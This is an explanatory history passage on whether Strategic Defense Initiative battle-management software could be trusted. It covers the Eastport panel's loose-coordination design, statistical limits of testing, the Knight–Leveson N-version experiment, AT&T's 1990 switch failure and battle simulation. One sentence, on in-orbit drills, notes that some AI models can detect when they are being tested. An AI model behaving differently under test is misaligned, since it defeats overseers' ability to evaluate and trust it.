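Extra computing power, like extra weapons, could make the software simpler. The Eastport Study Group thought the most error-prone part of a program usually came from trying to make it run efficiently. It preferred "brute-force" algorithms, which do a calculation the long way and avoid special cases. To find the missile nearest to each weapon, for instance, a brute-force program would measure the distance from every weapon to every missile. A more efficient program might divide the sky into regions and search only the closest ones, but its programmer would then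 have to deal with missiles that cross a boundary during the search.

Unlike the Fletcher team, the panel assumed that computing power in space would be plentiful, though it admitted that this was not yet true. The designers of the Space Shuttle's computers had aimed for an average of 1,000 hours between failures, and the panel thought a satellite that had to run unattended for ten years would need about a hundred times that. Snyder also noted that more computing power would require heavier power sources in orbit.

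Some of the spare computing power would go on runtime checks, which test a program's results while it is running. One kind sets bounds on a value to catch, say, a physically absurd speed. Another attaches units to numbers. This check would stop the calculation with a fatal error if the program added metres to grams, but would report the mistake and convert the figures if it added metres to nautical miles.

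The panel also wanted important estimates to carry error bars, so that one bad reading could not spread through the system unnoticed. If sensor readings conflict and the software reports 600 ± 400 missile launches, commanders have reason to doubt that an attack of this size is under way. A report of 600 ± 4, based on several independent assessments that nearly match, could justify activating the defence. Parts of the software would also rate one another's credibility, and could instruct a malfunctioning unit to restart or suggest that the others ignore it.

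Because runtime checks slow a program down, the panel suggested using the most cautious methods only for critical calculations such as weapons release, while software for pointing an antenna could be conventional. The panel took a similar view of mathematical proof and named the code for weapons release and communication security as good candidates. Even there, it thought keeping the code simple from the start would do more to make it trustworthy than proving it correct.

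These methods would catch many ordinary programming mistakes, but they protect less well against an enemy who does something unexpected. The panel itself mentioned that the Soviet Union might build faster-burning rockets. If programmers had set an upper limit on a missile's acceleration, a runtime check might reject accurate readings of real missiles. Error bars can also mislead. Sensors that run the same faulty software may agree closely on the wrong number, and the resulting ± 4 would make commanders more confident when they should be less so.

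### Where the complexity goes

Lipton proposed independent armed satellites, which would loosen coordination further than the panel's tree of battle groups. But a satellite that works alone has to detect missiles, track them, choose among them, aim, and check the results, so its own program may be large.

Later estimates give some idea of the software's size. The Heritage Foundation reported that SDIO expected a decentralized defence to need 20 to 40 million lines of code, including four to six million for battle management. For Brilliant Pebbles, a later plan for thousands of small interceptor satellites, Heritage cited private estimates of 100,000 to 200,000 lines for the computers in the interceptors and 700,000 overall. Such counts are very rough. The same Heritage paper put the Navy's Aegis system at about 16 million lines, while the Office of Technology Assessment had given about 2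 million instructions.

Even so, a program of 100,000 lines is far more manageable than one of several million. It is also 200 times the length of the longest programs that Parnas had seen anyone prove correct. Bowyer noted that Parnas explicitly said at the MIT debate that his argument did not depend on size.

Cohen, who also spoke at MIT, suggested that size might "be an asset rather than a liability", according to *Video Review*, an account of the debate. One possible advantage is that many small satellites are harder to destroy than a few big ones. In its report the panel compared 40,000 satellites of 100 kg with 400 satellites of 10,000 kg. It thought the larger number would survive an attack better, but could not find a good quantitative argument for either option. With more satellites, each would also have more neighbours to exchange data with.

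Parnas's objection that the satellites would need one another's data is harder to answer. According to the Arms-Discussion Digest, Lipton replied in the Stanford debate that the defence might do without several views of the same object if each satellite had "teraflop" computing power (a trillion calculations a second). That was far beyond any computer of 1985, and although more computing power would help a satellite make better use of its readings, it could not supply missing ones. A camera measures direction much better than distance. An accuracy of one arcsecond, which the panel thought achievable, fixes an object's position to within about 5 metres sideways at 1,000 km, but a single image does not show how far away the object is. A second satellite looking from another angle can supply the distance. A lone satellite could carry a radar, or watch for longer and work out the object's path,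 though the second method is harder while a missile's engines are still changing its course.

Decoys make shared data even more valuable. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also spoke at Stanford, described a countermeasure he called anti-simulation, making real weapons look like decoys. For example, the Soviet Union could launch old boosters as decoys and program its real missiles to stagger in flight like them. Telling the two apart might take readings from several sensors over a long period.

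Snyder calculated that an attack by 1,400 missiles, each with ten warheads and ten decoys for every warhead, would put 154,000 objects in the sky. If each passed from one battle group to another just twice in a 25-minute midcourse phase, the groups would have to make about 200 handovers a second. Computers can exchange messages much faster than that, but whenever a handover failed, the next group would have to work out again whether the object was a warhead or a decoy.

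The panel's 20 percent result concerned which missile to shoot at during boost, before the missiles release their decoys, so it does not answer this objection.

Loose coordination removes some of the complexity. Nobody has to write a program that keeps a worldwide file of tracks consistent from one millisecond to the next, and that may have been the hardest program in the Fletcher model. Other complexity moves into the connections between groups. Satellites have to determine which group they belong to as they drift apart. The communication network has to find new routes as they move, resist jamming, avoid flooding itself with messages, and avoid deadlock, in which several parts wait for one another indefinitely.

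The Eastport Study Group listed most of these network problems and said that the algorithms needed substantial research. It also conceded that neither analysis nor simulation could fully predict the behaviour of any large network that keeps changing. It proposed that human operators monitor the network, recognise undesirable patterns and correct them. This is a sensible way to run a network in peacetime, but in a war of about half an hour it conflicts with Parnas's premise that there would be no time for repairs.

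Parnas gave the Stanford audience an example of trouble between independent systems. A fraudster had made a cheque for $38,000 with one bank's magnetic code and another bank's name and address. The cheque went back and forth between the two banks for a long time before anyone noticed, and by then the money was gone. Lipton replied that the whole banking system had not collapsed. This is a good reply for a defence that can accept local losses, but it is less reassuring if an enemy who finds such a trick can use it against every battle group on the same day.

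Engineers faced a similar problem in a later American missile defence that connected existing systems. *Developing dependable software for a system of systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, found that nobody could predict how the connected systems would behave together. The panel's plan had an advantage because SDIO could design the connections first. The panel suggested starting with common rules for exchanging messages and building the rest of the defence around them, so that engineers could add a new sensor without rewriting everything else. It acknowledged that designing such "open systems" was still very much a research topic. An error in the common rules could also affect every group that used them.

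At MIT, Seitz defended the panel's position, arguing that engineers understand hierarchies well, that a hierarchy suits both the flow of information and the physical layout of the defence, and that it divides the software into modules that people can build reliably. Bowyer thought this did not refute Parnas. He summarized the exchange, in terms he admitted were over-simplified, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." The panel's report did offer an answer about testing, which relied on the battle groups being independent of one another.

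## Judging the whole system from tests of independent parts

Parnas relied most on the premise that nobody could test the defence realistically before a war. The Eastport Study Group replied that engineers could test each battle group separately and infer from the results how the whole defence would perform. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can run a full-scale test of a missile defence, because that would take a nuclear war.
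2. Nobody can run a full-scale test of the country's nuclear missiles either, but planners can still trust them, because each missile works independently of the others.
3. A loosely coordinated defence would also consist of independent parts.
4. Engineers can therefore test the parts one at a time. If each part works, "its independence allows one to infer that the whole will work also".

The panel accepted that a defence's effectiveness would be only hypothetical if nobody could test it convincingly. The panel's claim that the software could be trustworthy therefore depended heavily on whether the parts would be independent.

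### The comparison with nuclear missiles

The panel gave the example of a missile that was on target in 16 of 20 tests. Planners can expect about 80 percent of such missiles to reach their targets in a real attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

However, 16 successes in only 20 tests are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. A planner with 1,000 of these missiles should therefore allow for an average of anywhere between 560 and 940 arriving. Firing more missiles does not remove this uncertainty, because they all have the same unknown success rate. More tests would narrow the range, to about 74 to 85 percent if 160 of 200 succeeded.

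A country that relies on retaliation can tolerate the wider range, since even 560 nuclear warheads would do terrible damage. A defence has less room for error. If it stops 56 percent of an attack when its owner expected 94 percent, 44 percent of the warheads get through instead of 6 percent, more than seven times as many.

The panel also trusted the missiles because the American nuclear force was diverse. The United States could strike with bombers, land-based missiles or submarine-launched missiles. If the Soviet Union found a way to defeat one, the other two would still deter it.

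Diversity matters because the panel's idea of independence was narrow. Even if one missile's failure never causes another's, every missile of the same type could have the same design flaw, such as a guidance error on untried flight paths. Bombers would probably not have that flaw. The comparison therefore supports trust in a missile defence only if the defence is diverse as well as loosely coordinated.

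A missile's test flight also resembles its wartime task more closely than a battle group's test would. The missile flies to a fixed target that planners chose in advance, while a battle group has to deal with whatever the enemy launches, possibly including decoys that no American engineer has seen.

### How a common-cause failure changes the odds

Suppose a defence has 100 armed satellites that fail independently, each with an 80 percent chance of working in a battle. On average, 80 would work. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. In about 95 percent of battles, between 72 and 88 would work.

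In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes many parts fail together. The example now includes a 5 percent chance of such a failure, which would disable every satellite.

| | Independent failures only | With a 5% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of satellites working | 80 | 76 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | about 18 |
| Chance that fewer than 60 work | about 1 in a million | about 5% |
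| Chance that none work | about 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 5% |

The average hardly changes, but total failure goes from practically impossible to a 1 in 20 risk.

Separate tests might not reveal this. If engineers tested every satellite 20 times in peacetime, the 2,000 results would let them estimate the ordinary success rate to within about 2 percentage points. But if the common-cause failure happens only during a large attack, or only when the enemy uses a certain kind of jamming, it would not occur in any of those tests.

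Even if the satellites fail independently, having many of them gives less protection than it seems to, because the panel estimated that only about 10 percent might be in position to fire during the boost phase. In the example, that is 10 satellites. On average 8 of them would work, but there is about a 3 percent chance that five or fewer would.

### Why 3,000 trials would be necessary

To measure how often the whole defence fails, engineers would need trials of the whole defence. Suppose it has a probability p of failing catastrophically in any one battle. The chance of getting through n independent trials without such a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough trials that a defence with p = 0.001 would have passed them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

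0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is about 3,000.

At one trial a day this would take more than eight years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Engineers could support a weaker claim, that the failure rate is no higher than 5 percent, with only 59 trials if none failed.

Each trial must also be representative, exposing the defence to a fresh and realistic attack. If 100 satellites face the same simulated attack, that counts as one trial for a common-cause failure, not 100. Strictly speaking, engineers would have to restart the count after any software change that might matter, and the panel expected the defence to keep changing throughout its life.

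The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz, concluded in 1988 that dependable software for advanced missile defences would be very hard to produce because realistic testing was so difficult.

The panel's argument was partly a way around this problem. If engineers know from the design that battle groups cannot affect one another and share no weaknesses, they do not need thousands of trials to show it. The argument then depends on how well engineers can know this from the design.

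### What could make battle groups fail together

Loose coordination removes one important way that battle groups could all fail together. If they do not depend on a shared file of tracks, a wrong entry cannot mislead them all. The panel expected an error in one group to affect only that group, whereas an error in a centralized system could affect the whole defence.

But groups that never exchange messages can still fail at the same time if they run the same program. Suppose the program misclassifies a new type of Soviet rocket as a decoy. Every group that detects the rocket will make the same error, even if the groups are thousands of kilometres apart.

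The panel's remedy was to buy the groups from different companies, each of which could use its own hardware and software "within the same system protocols". The groups would then share less code, but they would all still use the protocols, the common rules for exchanging messages. If the protocols didn't specify what a satellite should do when two messages arrived in the wrong order, several companies might handle this in incompatible or equally bad ways.

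Enemy attack is another common cause of failure. Unlike ordinary equipment faults, attacks can be aimed at weaknesses that many satellites share, and an enemy would have every reason to do this. A jamming method that defeats one sensor probably defeats every sensor of the same type, and the enemy can use it everywhere on the same day. Under attack, failures would therefore be neither rare nor independent, as Parnas had warned.

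A large attack would also put a heavy load on many groups at once. The panel itself warned that operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's work, can seem to run perfectly under light loads but fail under heavier ones, when delays and faults combine in ways their programmers did not expect. It said that simple oversights cause most of these failures. A battle group that had passed its tests with 20 missiles might therefore fail with 200, and its neighbours might be facing 200 at the same time. Engineers could reduce this risk by testing each group with simulated targets at the heaviest load they could imagine.

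The panel's own design also includes a task that its argument does not cover, setting priorities among warheads in midcourse. No single group does this job, so tests of single groups cannot show that it works, and the panel had to rely on simulation. This exception is large because midcourse is the phase in which the space-based defence could use the most weapons. According to the simulations the panel cited, 30 to 40 percent of the orbiting weapons could take part in midcourse, compared with about 10 percent in the boost phase.

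### Design diversity

The panel's main protection against shared mistakes was design diversity, which means building the same function in several different ways. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, in which several teams, working separately, each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and another program, the voter, accepts the answer that most of them give.

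Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. If the versions fail independently, at least two will be wrong together on only about 3 inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²), so voting cuts the failure rate more than 300-fold. But if one input in 10,000 is hard enough that all three versions get it wrong, the voter will accept a wrong answer or find no majority at least that often, and voting can cut the failure rate at most tenfold.

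Engineers were already using the method in the 1980s. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled movable wing surfaces called slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed by too much. Backup procedures then let the pilots fly on and land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Both systems could stop safely, but a missile defence cannot, because a battle group that shuts down when its programs produce different results lets the missiles through.

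The Eastport Study Group recommended research on N-version programming but did not assume that it worked. It asked for larger experiments than anyone had been able to run, and for studies of how likely "highly correlated programmer errors" were. It recognised that such errors would be an argument against the technique.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A month after the panel reported, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published an experiment on this question in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By coincidence, the experiment used a small missile defence program. They had presented their first results at a conference the previous summer.

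Students at the two universities wrote 27 versions of the program, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. The problem came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email so that nobody would get an informal hint. Before accepting a version, they ran it on its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every version.

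They then ran every version on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on a case if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong. They estimated that a million such cases equaled about 20 years of real use.

Most of the versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not plausibly explain it.

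One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and one version from California failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided less than once on average. The similarities were therefore not due to students in the same classroom thinking alike.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but a computer's rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They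 did not blame the specification for these mistakes. The programmer with the most professional experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still helped. According to figures the two researchers published later, the average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one case in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

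### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said proper N-version programming needed strict rules for development and communication, more testing, and a larger problem. They pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams each wrote a program in a different language. The researchers removed 82 faults from the programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

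Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can give wrong outputs on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. This had puzzled them in their own data until they looked at what the programs computed along the paths that led to the failures. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance, so it could not contradict their result.

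They also argued that the UCLA programs had less room to differ. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, partly so that the voter could compare intermediate results. Their own specification was six pages long and described only what the program had to do. In general, the more closely the voter has to compare the programs, the more alike they have to be, which limits how diverse their designs can be.

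The best evidence in the dispute came from a larger study led by David Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, using a method close to the one in the UCLA study, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 cases. They too rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why engineers had hoped for a better result. Machine parts that wear out tend to fail independently, so spare parts add a great deal of reliability. Design faults do not come from wear, and there is no similar reason to expect them to be independent.

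More testing might have helped less than the critics supposed. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the shared failures. If most programmers overlook a case, the people who design the tests may well overlook it too.

Knight and Leveson tested short programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and said that their result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming as though the versions failed independently, not that the technique was useless.

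Two other NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing could not establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, with or without multiple versions. In commercial aviation, the usual target for critical systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the same calculation as before, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They added that experiments could not confirm that versions fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to let anyone assume it without proof.

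Cost was the other major obstacle, since writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are again experimenting with many versions. But versions from one model, or from models trained on much the same code, may well contain the same mistakes, so programmers would still have to measure how often the versions fail together.

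### Diversity between battle groups

The panel also wanted different battle groups to run different programs, which is less demanding than N-version programming. N-version programming uses a voter to pick the majority answer, so it fails when most versions give the same wrong answer. Under the panel's approach, the defence loses only the groups whose programs fail, and the others can keep shooting.

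For this purpose the experiment is fairly encouraging. No input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. If each battle group had run a different version, at least 70 percent of the groups would have handled even the worst case correctly, so the loss would have been serious but far from total.

There are two reasons to expect worse results in a real war. The test cases were random, whereas an enemy would look for the inputs that defeat the most programs. The students also worked from a specification that earlier researchers had corrected while using it. Nobody had a reliable specification for SDI, and if every company worked from the same wrong description of Soviet decoys, all their programs could contain the same error.

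Diversity also requires more tests. With 200 tests of a single design that succeeds 80 percent of the time, SDIO could estimate its success rate to within about 6 percentage points. If SDIO divided those tests among ten designs, each would get only 20, and the range for each would again be about 56 to 94 percent. SDIO would know how well the ten designs performed on average, but it might not notice that one of them was bad.

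### One program in 114 telephone switches

In 1990 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) sent long-distance calls through 114 large switches. Each was a computer that could route calls, detect its own faults and restart itself. On 15 January the network began to fail at about 2:25 p.m. and did not recover until about 11:30 p.m. As Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, customers dialled 148 million calls that day and the network completed only 83 million.

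Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. In mid-December the company had loaded new software into all 114 switches so that they would react more quickly when a neighbouring switch came back into service. The failure then spread as follows:

1. A switch in New York detected a fault in a piece of equipment. It stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and sent a message to warn the other switches.
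2. When it was ready, it started sending calls again. With the new software, the first of these calls was also the signal that the switch had recovered.
3. A switch that received this call began to update its records. If a second call arrived from New York before it had finished, the program tried to carry out an instruction that made no sense, and the switch shut itself down.
4. That switch then warned its own neighbours, restarted and began sending calls, which could bring down the next switch in the same way.

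Engineers stopped the chain reaction by reducing the number of messages, which gave the switches time to finish restarting.

AT&T had spare equipment, but it ran the same program. According to BTW Media, which summarises the company's technical account, each switch had a duplicate processor for these messages. If two calls arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during an update, the first processor could fail. The duplicate would then take over and could fail in the same way.

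The company told Sims that the fault could have started at any of the switches and that the program had caused no major problems before. A month of service on 114 switches is more than 3,000 switch-days. If those had been independent trials, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a major failure was below 1 in 1,000 per switch per day. But the switches shared one program and one network, so there had been only about 30 daily trials of the whole network. At the same confidence level, 30 days without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 10 percent a day.

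The fault lay in how one switch responded to two messages, and AT&T later reproduced it in a laboratory. A tester could have found it beforehand by sending a second call during the update, so this case does not show that tests of single parts are useless. The company said it had tested the software rigorously but had not predicted this combination of events.

The failure was also only partial. More than half of the day's calls went through, and by the Office of Technology Assessment's standard it would have been catastrophic only if a tenth or less had. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later analysis, credits AT&T's durable hardware and extensive testing with preventing many other problems. But engineers needed about nine hours to restore the service, and a missile defence would have had about half an hour.

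AT&T's switches were not independent in the panel's sense, because each one responded to its neighbours' messages. But battle groups would also have to exchange status reports, hand targets over to one another, and often restart after damage. The panel's plan to use several suppliers would have given more protection, since the chain reaction would probably have reached fewer switches if half of them had run a different program.

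More telephone failures in June 1991 showed that having several operators does not guarantee this kind of diversity. Customers of different regional companies in California and Pennsylvania lost service, and investigators noticed that all the affected areas used the same kind of computerized signalling system. The system's maker, DSC Communications, blamed flaws in its own software, Time reported. That September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to ask telephone companies for safeguards to keep a failure in one part of a network from spreading. Such safeguards would have helped against a chain reaction like AT&T's, but they could not prevent two separate networks from failing if both ran the same faulty program.

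## Simulation, testing in service and the telephone network

Tests of single battle groups could not show how well the groups would set priorities together in midcourse, or whether one unusual attack would make many of them fail at once. The Eastport Study Group relied on simulation for these questions, with computers playing out an imaginary battle and feeding it to the defence's software. The panel thought that simulation could largely but not completely replace ordinary testing if SDIO did it with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse". Supporters of the programme also cited the American telephone network, which they said already ran on software just as large and had worked without a full test beforehand.

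### How a simulated battle would work

The panel's simulator keeps a "battlefield map", a record of where every object in the battle is at each moment. Smaller simulators connect this map to the battle management software:

- A sensor simulator reads the map and passes on a partial and distorted version of it. Its chance of detecting a missile depends on the missile's distance, angle and brightness.
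- A communication simulator carries messages between sensors, battle managers and weapons, and garbles some of them.
- A weapon simulator decides whether each shot hits, and the simulator updates the map.

The software being tested could be a rough model, a prototype or the finished program.

The panel wanted simulators at several levels of detail because detailed simulations are slow. It expected the most detailed models of sensors and weapons to run orders of magnitude slower than real time. At a thousandth of real speed, a half-hour battle would take about three weeks to simulate. Simulators for comparing strategies would have to leave out most of the detail so that they could run many battles, each much faster than real time. Engineers would therefore have to condense the detailed results into simpler models, and any mistake in condensing them would affect every battle simulated with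 those models.

### Several simulators, red teams and injected faults

SDIO was planning a central simulation facility, the National Test Bed. The panel did not want it to have a monopoly, because several groups building simulators could compare results and find one another's mistakes. It also feared that a single facility would become secret and hard to access, which would reduce confidence in its results. The panel wanted at least one independent party to check every part of every simulator.

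However, the panel also wanted all the simulators to use the same underlying models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. This weakens the comparison, because a disagreement between two simulators would probably reveal a programming mistake, but they might agree only because they share the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys.

The attacks would come from red teams, groups of people who play the enemy and look for ways to beat the defence. The panel urged SDIO to spend heavily on them and noted that SDIO had already decided to set them up. Red teams are useful because they have no stake in the design, though they have to guess what Soviet engineers would think of.

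Testers would also deliberately put errors into the battle management system and simulate the loss of components. The panel said that NASA had found its own "trouble-simulators" most valuable. Experience with Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s, supports this advice. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Safeguard's experienced engineers realised only when they tested a prototype that they had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. They had built in a general mechanism for handling faults, so they could correct this within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the code.

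### Testing satellites in orbit

The panel proposed in-line testing, in which real parts would replace simulated ones as engineers finished them, and the tests would continue after deployment. To test a battle group in orbit, controllers would send simulated data to its sensors, let its real computers and radio links respond, and simulate the effects of its weapons. Engineers now test self-driving cars with similar mixtures of real and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that a real vehicle can drive among virtual traffic.

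The panel's best answer to the problem of failures shared by many battle groups was simulation. It imagined simulations that ran partly on the ground and partly on the satellites, so controllers could in principle give every battle group a heavy simulated attack at the same moment. Such a drill might well reveal a chain reaction of the kind that later brought down AT&T's switches. The panel wanted SDIO to rerun its tests after every software change, even one that nobody expected to matter, and controllers could repeat the drill each time. Conventional software would also respond to a drill as it would to a real attack unless somebody had programmed it to tell the two apart, whereas some AI models can now detect tests without being programmed to.

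An in-line test does not show what a sensor's optics would see through the glare of nuclear explosions if the simulated data enter the system behind those optics. More importantly, people still have to invent the attack that the test simulates. Real rocket launches would test the sensors to some extent, but an enemy could keep its best decoys for the war.

### Prototypes to throw away

The panel expected the first versions of the software to be wrong. It quoted Brooks's advice, "Plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". Its prototypes, each requiring about 25 person-years (roughly a dozen programmers for two years), were meant to help determine which designs were feasible and what the specification should contain.

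Each team would choose its own design and start with rough approximations of the sensors and weapons. It would run its prototype in the simulators, and SDIO would judge the result on performance, cost and testability. If the prototype showed that the specification was wrong or incomplete, the team would revise the specification and try again, from scratch if necessary. As successful prototypes grew, the simulations would become more detailed.

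The panel contrasted this with the "waterfall diagram", which shows a project moving in one direction from requirements to design, coding, testing and delivery. It said real projects keep going back to earlier steps. The panel wanted contractors to feel free to report that their first approach had failed or that SDIO had set them a badly posed problem. It therefore said SDIO should buy the prototypes under research contracts, because "the government does not know exactly what it wants".

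The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that an error typically costs 100 times more to correct once a program is in service than while people are still writing the requirements. Adams reported that removing an error also has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new one. If that chance p is the same for every correction, removing one error and all the errors that follow from correcting it takes 1/(1 − p) corrections on average, about 1.05 at the low end and 2 at the high end. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that after enough changes, each new change to a complex program adds more errors than it removes, and programmers have to start over. Programmers had started over at least five times on the Navy's tactical data system, first built in the early 1960s.

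The panel acknowledged that prototypes have limits too, mainly because a system much larger than its prototype may run into an entirely new set of problems. Adams gave the example of a worldwide military command network that carried messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but whose performance fell sharply when its operators connected more regional centres during an exercise.

SDI's requirements would also keep changing, even after several rounds of prototypes. The developers of large systems at the Office of Technology Assessment's workshop all agreed that programmers should not start on the real software without a clear statement of what it had to do. Prototypes can help produce that statement, but the office pointed out that the Soviet Union would partly control how often the requirements changed, since each new countermeasure might call for new software and new tests.

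Some developers were unsure whether the software was feasible but thought it was worth trying, provided the government was prepared to give up if nobody could show that the result was trustworthy. Prototypes could then count as evidence against the programme as well as for it.

### What a simulated battle can show

If the software does well in a simulated battle, people might draw any of three conclusions:

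- The program does what its specification says.
- The defence would survive the attacks that its designers and red teams have imagined.
- The defence would survive the attack that an enemy actually launches.

Simulation can provide good evidence that a program meets its specification, although even this is harder than it sounds. *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989), a study written for SDIO, described the technology for testing large, distributed, real-time software as "still in its infancy". One gap it listed was the lack of good "oracles", meaning ways of telling what a program's correct output would be. Testers know which objects in a simulation are warheads, so they can count how many got through. It is much harder to tell whether the software chose the best of thousands of possible assignments of weapons to targets.

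Simulation is also the natural way to find out how a defence copes with the attacks people have imagined. It can cover far more cases than live tests, including some too dangerous, expensive or provocative to stage. Safeguard's live tests involved firing one or two missiles at a time at a test version of the system on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll.

Parnas denied that simulation could justify confidence that the software would work in a real attack. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he argued that the country would never trust the software because nobody could verify its correctness by actual use. He also doubted that testers would find every serious error in the cases they did consider, but his argument does not depend on this. Commander Offutt replied that simulation could provide realistic testing. That reply succeeds only if simulation can justify confidence about a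 real attack, since the dispute was about whether the defence would work in a war.

A short calculation shows why more simulation does not settle the matter. Nobody could stage the roughly 3,000 wars needed to show that the rate of catastrophic failure was below 1 in 1,000, but a fast simulator could run 3,000 battles. Let s be the failure rate in battles like the simulated ones. Let q be the chance that the real attack differs from all of them in some way that matters, and r the chance that the defence fails catastrophically if it does. The overall chance of catastrophic failure is then

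(1 − q)s + qr.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance (q) that the enemy's attack is unlike the simulated ones, a 50 percent chance (r) that the system fails if it is, and a 1 in 1,000 chance (s) that the system fails if it isn't. The overall chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10.1 percent. If SDIO simulated 3 million battles without a failure, s would fall to about 1 in a million, but the overall chance would still be about 10 percent. Only a better guess at the enemy's attack, or a design that copes better with surprises, would reduce it much further. After the first few thousand battles, good red teams are therefore worth more than faster computers. The figures for q and r are made up, and SDIO had no way of measuring either. The enemy would also be trying to make both as large as possible.

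Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would be particularly difficult for SDI, because the simulator would have to account for the effects of many nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and for countermeasures that people could only guess at.

Simulators can mislead even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real trials of AI agents that controlled devices in a smart home. An advanced simulator showed no failures in 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures with the real lights. Each lasted less than a second, so a check of the light's final state missed it. More encouragingly, the researchers used measurements from some real trials to predict failures on a control path they had never physically measured.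 That approach might have worked for SDI's own sensors and rockets, which engineers could physically test, but it would have been less useful against decoys that no American had seen.

### The telephone network as a precedent

Solomon Buchsbaum, the AT&T Bell Laboratories executive who had opposed Parnas at the Senate hearing, had also chaired the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted his testimony that comparable systems on the ground had demonstrated "most if not all of the essential attributes" of battle management. He considered the public telephone network the most relevant of them.

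The telephone network resembled the system SDI needed in several ways. It joined many computers over a large area, ran continuously, detected many of its own faults and sent calls around broken equipment. But it did not have to meet SDI's most important requirement, which was to work in its first battle against an enemy who was trying to destroy it.

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, supported the programme as an outsider, not an official. In a letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that AT&T's program for electronic switching had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with up to 10 million instructions and about 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He said that it had "worked well from the moment it was put into operation", although nobody had tested it in "battle". To make such programs reliable, he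 wrote, mathematicians could prove parts of them correct and have a computer check the proofs, and engineers could simulate battles more complex and demanding than a real attack.

The figure of 50 million lines is doubtful. Three days earlier, in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy gave the length of the AT&T program as about 10 million instructions. The discrepancy matters little to the reply to Parnas, whose argument did not depend on size.

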